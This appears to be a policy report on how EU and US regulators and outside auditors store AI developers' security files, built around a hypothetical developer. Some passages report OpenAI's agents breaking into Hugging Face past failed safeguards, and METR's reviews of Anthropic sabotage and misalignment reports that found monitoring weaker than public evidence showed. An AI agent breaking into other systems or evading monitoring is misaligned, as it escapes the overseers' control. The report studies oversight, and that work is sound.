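| Entry | Would the AI Office receive it under the Code? | Likely ground for refusing a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encryption | Yes, as a security measure | None, if Larkfield already advertises it |
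| 2. Sites | Not expressly, though Larkfield must keep its own register of where the weights are | Public security or commercial interests |
| 3. Forty-one readers | The access limits, but perhaps not the number | Commercial interests |
| 4. Alarm threshold | The alarm, but probably not the number | Public security |
| 5. Test result | Probably, in the testers' report | Commercial interests, more weakly after March |
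| 6. Open flaw | Probably, in the same report | Public security, until March |

The US Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have done the opposite, collecting the alarm threshold and probably missing the failed test. The Code's approach is better for a reviewer, who learns more from a test than from a setting, but it is riskier for Larkfield if the AI Office loses the file.

### The EU's records law

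The Commission must answer public requests for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the EU, may request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

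The exceptions are mandatory, unlike most of FOIA's exemptions. The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless an overriding public interest requires it. If only part of a document is protected, the Commission releases the rest.

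Larkfield would therefore want the Commission to treat its unfixed flaw as a matter of public security. That reading is plausible if the stolen model could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid, and the EU's courts give the institutions wide discretion in applying this exception. If the Commission relied on commercial interests instead, a journalist could argue that people who depend on the model have a stronger claim to know about the flaw.

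The courts require the harm from release to be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical, which resembles the American rule of 2016. They have relaxed this requirement for some kinds of file. In 2010 the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that its files on state subsidies to companies were confidential, without examining each document. But in January 2020 it refused to apply such a presumption to study reports that drug companies had submitted to get their drugs approved, and it upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release them. The companies had to explain specifically how release would hurt them.

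A model report looks more like a drug company's study report, because a developer files it routinely at launch. A file that the AI Office demanded while investigating Larkfield would look more like the subsidy files. Article 78 supports secrecy in both cases but probably doesn't settle the question. It requires regulators to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001 on public access to documents, so it leaves more room for argument than an American withholding statute does.

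A court ruling on a request for an AI developer's security documents is probably some years away. Developers could not have sent the AI Office their first files under the Code before the summer of 2025, and cases in the General Court commonly take more than a year.

National authorities answer requests for official documents under their own countries' laws, and Sweden's gives the public particularly broad access. Article 78 binds all of these authorities, but whether they can keep a developer's information confidential could still depend on how a national court reconciles the article with national law, much as protection of the pathogen records in Texas depended on state law.

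### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's timetable lists Article 78, the confidentiality article, among the provisions that applied from 2025, so regulators had to protect whatever developers sent them in the year before enforcement began. The institute's copy of Article 78 shows the 2026 date instead.

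During that year the AI Office could ask for documents but could not punish a refusal. Now the Commission may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Fines on model developers can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.

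The panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt a demand for information the panel needs for its work. Article 78 would require its members to keep the answers confidential, but each member who reads them is another person a thief could approach.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments of July 8, 2026, kept these powers. It also gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain products, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a Larkfield chatbot. According to Osborne Clarke, the AI Office can inspect the company, order it to retain documents, and appoint outside auditors to help monitor it. The office may use the information it collects only to apply the Act.

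Under the same provision, information from this monitoring "shall be shared with the relevant competent authorities of the Member States", which leaves the AI Office little choice. A security weakness it found while checking Larkfield's chatbot could reach several national regulators, each with its own network and staff. A company under investigation may see the AI Office's file on it, but not other bodies' confidential information.

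### Intrusions into the Commission's systems

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, so the safety of Larkfield's file presumably depends largely on the Commission's security. In 2022 the EU's Court of Auditors found that the EU institutions' preparations for cyberattacks did not match the threat. In response, a 2023 regulation requires each institution to manage its cyber risks systematically, assess its own defences, and report significant incidents within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service.

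The Commission disclosed three security incidents in 2026. The January incident involved software from Ivanti, which also made the device through which an intruder had entered the US chemical plants' system. The January incident may have exposed some staff details, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026).

CERT-EU (2026) published an unusually full account of the March breach. The Commission used Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, and received through the normal update channel a version that attackers had tampered with. On March 19 the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They searched for more keys the same day and attached a new one to an existing user to avoid notice.

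An unusual volume of traffic helped trigger alerts on March 24, and the Commission shut off the stolen key the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which an extortion group published on March 28. The data came from websites of up to 71 clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and almost 52,000 files of outgoing email, most of them automated notices with little content. Some of the notices may have quoted messages from the public.

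The account served public websites, which should never hold a developer's security file, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into other accounts, although the stolen key might have let them. The alarm that caught them responded in part to the size of the theft, so it might not detect the theft of something as small as Larkfield's six entries, which would fit in a short email.

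The October attack reached further into the Commission. According to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, the first signs appeared on October 22, and the attack reportedly disrupted staff systems, including payroll and translation, for more than ten days. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a free hacking platform released in July that relies on commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. The FBI had warned that some intrusions using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

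The Commission confirmed the attack on November 19, four weeks after detecting it and following a report in POLITICO. A spokesman said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective, and that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly. Four days later, the Commission warned that the attackers had taken names and email addresses from EU Academy, its training website for outsiders (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). The spokesman would not say whether the campaign was under control.

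None of these reports mentions AI developers' files, and the investigation of the October attack was still open in late November. The spokesman's argument for silence has some merit while defenders are still at work, but it doesn't justify keeping the news from a company whose documents may be in the affected system. After a private warning, Larkfield could change its alarm threshold within minutes and bring forward the repair of the backup service. The Code could fix this by having the AI Office promise to warn signatories within 24 hours, the same deadline EU institutions have for telling CERT-EU.

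### Deleting the file

The duty to delete is the clearest difference from American practice. Article 78 requires a regulator to delete data as soon as it no longer needs them for the original purpose, whereas US agencies generally cannot destroy federal records at will. As a result, the CDC keeps laboratories' security plans for ten years, and CISA still held up to sixteen years of chemical plants' documents when an intruder got in. In practice, the AI Office could define the purpose broadly. It can penalise an infringement for up to five years for the products it supervises, which gives it a reason to keep evidence that long. Deletion must also follow other EU and national law, which may include rules on archives. If the AI Office deleted Larkfield's January file in April, an intruder in October could not steal it from the AI Office, but auditors could no longer use it to check whether the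 AI Office had noticed the open flaw.

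## The secret US review framework and the lawsuit over it, 2026

The US government reviews advanced AI models under a framework that it finished in the summer of 2026 but has not published. Companies outside the process cannot check its terms on confidentiality, storage or deletion. The European Union, by contrast, has published the rules under which its AI Office collects developers' documents.

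### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

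Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model after the government's access period and before general release. Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the framework to define them. It does not specify whether reviewers must encrypt what they receive, when they must delete it, or how soon they must warn a developer after a break-in. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government. If a reviewing agency lost Larkfield's documents, Larkfield could sue only under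 a signed contract or another law.

These requirements protect a model while officials examine it. The order does not ask developers to describe how they secure their own systems, so Larkfield might complete the review without handing over a security file, though reviewers might still ask for one. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results.

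Developers might also describe their defences under a separate presidential memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI technologies, which the Congressional Research Service suggests could include joint testing. Larkfield could hardly get useful help with its backup service without telling those officials about the flaw.

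### What is known of the framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official acknowledged that some things are unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

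The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. These included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), and Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so industry has had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

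What the public knows of the contents comes from anonymous people briefed on the meetings. Most of it appeared on August 4 in an earlier article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, though officials told companies they were considering an extension.
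- During the 30 days, employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

The September article added that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

The term on employees is ambiguous. Protect Democracy, the group that later sued over the framework, takes it to mean the developer's staff. On that reading, Larkfield would have to reduce the number of people who can read the weights, currently forty-one, before a release. If the term means government staff, it guards against a leak by the reviewing agency. The reports also don't specify whether the high-security environment belongs to the developer or the government, which would determine whether a second copy of the weights exists.

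### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, confirms those found, and organises repairs. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports, but did not name the participating companies or publish the terms.

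Larkfield's entry 6 would more likely go through GOLD EAGLE, because the clearinghouse could warn other users of the backup service and get its maker to fix the flaw before March. Until the flaw is fixed, the report would be stored with reports of other companies' unrepaired flaws, and a thief who broke in could take them all.

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. In November, intruders hacked the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau. Developers would have reason to ask how the Treasury separates GOLD EAGLE's systems from the rest of its network, although the hack does not show that those systems are weak.

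The clearinghouse's legal protections depend on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to expire in December. A senior official conceded at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

### The halt in CAISI's publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main unit for testing AI models. It works with companies to evaluate models before release and has published information about their abilities. In June the White House told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The scope and length of the halt are uncertain.

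The order reportedly came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern might justify withholding some test details, such as a method that worked. It is a weaker reason to withhold overall results, since the UK's AI Security Institute still publishes how leading models perform in its hacking tests. These evaluations describe what a model can do, so stopping them does little to protect the developer's account of its own defences.

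### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that aims to stop American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. On August 7 it sent FOIA requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's text and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. For both programs, it also sought the legal authority and the names of companies that had joined, been invited or been considered.

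The group asked for fast processing. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to resubmit the request by another route. BIS and the Treasury had not answered by the ten-day deadline for deciding on fast processing. On September 1 the group sued, asking a federal court in Washington to make the agencies release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

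Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives several reasons for the hurry. Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the law behind GOLD EAGLE, and new models were already going through the review. Outside researchers studying how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July also could not tell whether the government tested for the same failure.

The complaint contrasts the government's silence with the response to that break-in. On August 26, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed and how it planned to improve them. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had invited, published their own analysis the same day. The comparison is fair for the lessons of an incident but less fair for unrepaired flaws, and OpenAI could choose what to leave out.

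The two sides reached an agreement in September and on September 15 narrowed the request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. They dropped the question of which developers had joined.

### The October 30 reply

ONCD answered for all four bodies on October 30. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. In its letter, the government maintained that it could not separate out any passage for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the Vaughn index that came with the letter.

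| Records | Size | Date | Exemptions claimed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 record, 7 pages | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, the 2015 information-sharing law, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 1 record, 7 pages | May 24, 2026 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
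| Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 28 records, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 | The names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes |

According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration refused to release information on the framework despite the September agreement. The refusal may not have violated the agreement, because an agency that agrees to answer a request can normally still claim exemptions.

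The index lists the framework's title, date and length, and shows that officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before the framework existed. It lists no record of terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may have given companies no written terms, or the search may have missed them.

No court had ruled on the exemptions by early November. A ruling would matter to developers beyond this case because the government is relying on the 2015 law as a withholding statute, and there is little case law on that use.

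### Secrecy for a developer's security file

Protect Democracy is not suing for any company's security file, and it told the court that it was not seeking classified information, including the hacking benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage. A ruling for the group could therefore make the framework public without exposing Larkfield's alarm threshold.

If Larkfield did send its file, the case for withholding it would be strong, because Exemption 4 would probably cover most of it. The 2015 law might also protect entries 4 to 6 if Larkfield shared them under that law. The law's limits on using shared information to penalise companies would suit a voluntary review better than a compulsory one.

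The framework's secrecy makes protection under Exemption 4 less certain. That protection is strongest when the government has promised confidentiality in writing, and the order leaves that promise to the framework, which companies could not copy in August. Participating developers may have signed separate agreements, which would solve the problem for them. But a smaller company deciding whether to join would not know what it was being offered.

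### Secrecy for the names of companies and partners

The case for keeping the developers' names secret is mixed. Press reports have already identified most of them, and the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* adds Microsoft and Meta, so withholding the names now would achieve little.

Trusted partners are less widely known. The government argues that their names come from customer lists, which is a fairly good argument under Exemption 4 because companies usually keep such lists private. There is also a security reason to withhold the names, though it does not appear in the index. An attacker who knew which hospital or bank had early access to Larkfield's model might find that organisation easier to break into than Larkfield.

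But the records also show what the government decided. Early access can be very valuable, and the complaint argues that nobody can check whether officials granted it for good reasons or out of favouritism. The group's request cites a Wall Street Journal report on President Trump's personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. The report is a reason to check, though it is not evidence that donations influenced any of these decisions.

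The agencies could address much of this concern without naming anyone by publishing the criteria for choosing partners and the number they accepted and refused. They could also release names after a model's public launch, when early access no longer makes a partner a special target. Partners that are the developer's customers might still object on commercial grounds, and whether their names could be withheld would then depend on Exemption 4.

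### Secrecy for the rules of the review

The government's case for withholding is weakest for the rules. It has withheld the framework under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, however, an official had defended keeping the text private even though it was unclassified, and the executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Officials may have classified the framework later, as *Milner* recognised the government can do, but the public does not know whether or when they did.

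The other two claims also have problems. Under the 2015 law, passages on how to store a model might count as defensive measures, but a rule about which models the government reviews describes neither a defensive measure nor a threat. Exemption 5, which covers privileged government communications, fits the draft executive order well because that record includes legal advice, but it fits the final framework poorly because officials had shown the text to several companies.

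There may still be good reasons to withhold part of the text. Any passages that name the building holding unreleased models, or explain how officials log access to them, would resemble entries 2 and 4 of the Larkfield file, and redaction would protect them. But it seems unlikely that all seven pages are equally dangerous, and staff at several rival companies have already seen them.

Groups on the left and right object to the secrecy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears heavy regulation, and its senior fellow Adam Thierer called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank on the right, had used similar language about licensing in June. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The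 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In September, more than two dozen organisations from both sides asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

Their doubts that the review is really voluntary rest partly on what happened to Anthropic. On June 12, ten days after the order, BIS gave the company ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS lifted the controls on June 30. The directive relied on different legal powers from the framework's, and Section 3 rules out compulsory licensing. Even so, a developer thinking of refusing a review would remember the episode and might feel equally unable to refuse a request for its security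 file.

Secrecy may also weaken the review. Industry sources told Semafor that companies officials have not briefed may decide not to join because they know too little about it. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the text private. Semafor's sources also said that officials had told companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

The pathogen program shows that a government can publish a review's rules while protecting the files. The CDC's security rules are public, so GAO could show in 2008 how vague they were, and the 2002 law does not withhold even the laboratories' records from Congress. The complaint alleges that neither the public nor Congress had seen the AI framework's rules by September. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear.

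### What outsiders cannot know about security files

Nobody outside the process can tell whether developers submit security files. The October index lists none, but the narrowed request did not ask for them, so their absence is not evidence either way.

If files exist, the public does not know where the government keeps them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so a file could end up on several networks. Intruders broke into at least four departments or agencies in the autumn of 2026. The reported rules on secure storage and access logs apply to models and may not cover documents.

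Almost all the records on trusted partners in the index are emails to AI labs, a small sign of how the review handles its papers. The government now argues that releasing these records would harm national security. Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not show which network carried the emails. If it was an ordinary one, the government sent information it considers dangerous over the kind of system that intruders have repeatedly entered.

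It is also unclear whether the unpublished framework limits how long agencies keep a developer's documents or requires a warning after a break-in. Even if it sets a time limit, federal records rules may prevent early deletion. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A similar question is whether the US government may pass a developer's documents to its allies.

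The companies at the August meeting may know some of the answers. Before sending anything, Larkfield could ask who will read the file, which system will hold it, when the agency will delete it and how quickly it would report a theft. For now, a developer can get those commitments only in private, and outsiders cannot check whether the government keeps them.

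## Outside auditors and ways to review without keeping the file, 2025 to 2026

Reviewers can judge how well a developer guards its models without taking its security file away. An outside auditor can read the file and report a conclusion, or officials can read it at the company and leave it there. In September 2026 the White House and six AI companies agreed on outside auditors, though mainly to check how the companies control their models' behaviour.

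### The accord of September 29

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

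1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

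The accord included no dates, but the administration's AI task force set some on December 3, when it met the six companies, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
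| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and hold its board meeting in January with no findings for the committee to read.

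It is also unclear how long the auditors will stay. The accord calls for "assessments", but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement about companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work. An auditor who stays for years will need access to sensitive documents for longer.

### What the auditors will see and whom they will tell

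Under the accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Those controls concern what models do. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, so an auditor could complete the assessment at Larkfield without opening most of its security file.

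The backup service is probably an exception, because a misbehaving model might follow the testers' route in reverse. An auditor checking that models can't reach systems they shouldn't would have good reason to ask for entries 5 and 6.

The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the listed recipients don't include government officials or the public. This would give Larkfield some protection, because a report that no federal agency holds can't be obtained through FOIA or stolen from an agency. But officials might learn only that Larkfield had hired an auditor. The auditor, a private firm, would also have a copy on its network, and its duty to keep that copy secret would come mainly from its contract.

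Those contracts matter because published accounts of the accord describe no secrecy terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

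Both measures have drawbacks. An employee who watches an auditor sees which files the auditor opens, and so learns what the auditor suspects. The ban on working at two companies would limit leaks of what auditors remember, but experts are few, and the ban would leave fewer of them for each company.

In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter asking that outside evaluators get the same access as a company's own assessors, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it. Evaluators with that access would know as much as insiders, so a thief could bribe or deceive them to get the same information.

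The outside inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows what terms a company may accept. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers conducted it over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

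### What Anthropic's redactions hid

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might act against people's interests. Anthropic redacts some passages before publishing these reports but has let METR read the redacted passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without the redactions. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic responded to more than two dozen questions.

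In October 2026 METR reviewed the section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in a later Anthropic risk report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This case shows that redactions can remove evidence that counts against a company, and that an outsider with the full text can notice. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it is poor evidence of motive. Anthropic may have had a sound reason, because an example of failed monitoring could teach someone how to evade it. An honest security team at Larkfield would black out the open flaw for the same reason.

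Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and its findings were more reassuring. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Such a statement would take almost no effort to write and would not help a thief. It would also partly fill a gap in California's and New York's laws, which do not name anyone who may check a developer's redactions. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, who may need the developer's goodwill to get access next time.

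### Proposals for confidential audits

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who set out what auditors would see at each of their four levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Models through an online connection, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Past incidents, unredacted safety arguments, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
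| 3 | Years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of that, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and they called their cost estimates highly uncertain.

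An audit that provides more assurance also exposes more of the security file. A level 1 auditor at Larkfield might never see entry 6, while a level 3 auditor could read every update for years. The proposal therefore combines deep access with strict controls: monitored company-issued devices, work on company premises, nondisclosure agreements, and penalties for auditors who mishandle information. It borrows the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, a group that may read confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

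To test how much access auditors need, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other models, varying how much of a model's inner workings each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies, a little access to the model's internals was crucial, and further access helped less.

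These tests examined models, most of them very small, and did not examine any company's security. The authors say the method could extend to documents and logs. Still, the finding on substituted answers is a warning for any design in which the reviewer sees only what the company chooses to show.

**Choosing auditors.** Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program and an independent body to inspect auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The accord includes neither, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound because two companies could meet the same deadline with very different audits.

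Vetting can also become political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Accreditation would let officials answer such attacks with published criteria. For auditors who handle security files, the criteria ought to include how well they guard their own networks, since a firm that audits several developers would be as tempting a target as a reviewing agency.

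**Conflicts of interest.** Under the proposal, an auditor's pay would not depend on its findings, lead auditors would own no shares directly in the company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Audit firms would avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client typically raises concern when it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees, but the paper concedes that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

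A company that picks and pays its auditor may still get a lenient one, and the paper calls for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The accord leaves the hiring to the companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies, so they too have an interest in the growth of auditing.

**Publishing the results.** The public would get a summary or a redacted report that describes the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. The company could correct factual errors before publication and have its objections recorded. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about the withheld material. Without that rule, Larkfield could cite security to keep the failed test from everyone.

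### How the risk grows with copies and years

The risk of a breach grows with each organization that keeps the file and each year it is kept. Suppose each holder independently has a 3 percent chance of a breach each year. Each then has a 0.97 probability of getting through a year without one, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97^(holders × years).

If each holder has an independent 3 percent chance of losing the file each year, the chance that at least one loses it is about 53 percent for five holders over five years (1 − 0.97^25) and about 6 percent for two holders over one year.

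The 3 percent is an assumption, because the known break-ins don't establish a rate. Other assumptions change the totals greatly, as this table shows.

| Yearly chance of a breach per holder | Five holders, five years | Two holders, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 22 percent | 2 percent |
| 3 percent | 53 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | 93 percent | 19 percent |

In every row, fewer holders and less time together cut the chance to between an eleventh and a fifth of what it was. Halving the number of holders has the same effect as halving the time.

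The assumption that breaches at different holders are independent is the weaker one. Agencies buy the same products, and flaws in Ivanti's software figured in incidents at both CISA and the European Commission. If all five holders were always breached together, the five-year chance of a breach would be only 14 percent, the same as for a single holder.

The sum counts breaches without weighting them by harm. Losing the Larkfield file in February, before the repair, would do far more harm than losing it in April. The sum excludes Larkfield's own copy because that copy exists whatever the government does.

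### Six ways to hold less

Officials could **read the file on the developer's premises** and leave with only their notes. The agency would then have no copy to lose, and probably none to produce under FOIA, though the notes would be agency records. But the company would keep the only copy and could alter it later. Texas A&M's investigation report, which has an unexplained date, shows how hard it can be to rule out alteration.

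A digital fingerprint, or hash, would help with that. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The agency could store the fingerprint and later check that the file Larkfield produced was the one its officials had read. Larkfield should add random text to the file before the fingerprint is calculated, because a thief with the fingerprint of a short, predictable document could otherwise test guesses at its contents until one matched.

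**View-only access** lets reviewers open the file from their own offices without downloading it. It saves travel, and the developer can log every visit and cut off access at once. But the log also lets the developer see which pages worry the reviewers. An intruder who steals a reviewer's login sees whatever the reviewer can see, and anyone can photograph a screen. The White House banned photographs of its AI review framework, but accounts of the contents still reached reporters.

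The agency could also keep **a graded finding in place of the file**, such as "access control: adequate". This leaves very little to steal, but also little to check, so an official who graded a friendly company generously would be hard to catch. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their evidence well enough for another auditor to reproduce the result, which is difficult if nobody keeps the evidence. They also warn that findings go out of date as systems change, so a grade needs an expiry date.

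**Splitting the file between bodies** means that no single break-in exposes everything. The same paper mentions dividing an audit so that different auditors assess different operations. But each reviewer may find their own part satisfactory while nobody sees how the parts fit together. Someone who read only entry 4 might approve Larkfield's alarm, and someone who read only entry 5 might think nine days was long enough to catch an intruder. A reviewer who read both would notice that an intruder using the backup service could copy the weights slowly without setting off the alarm.

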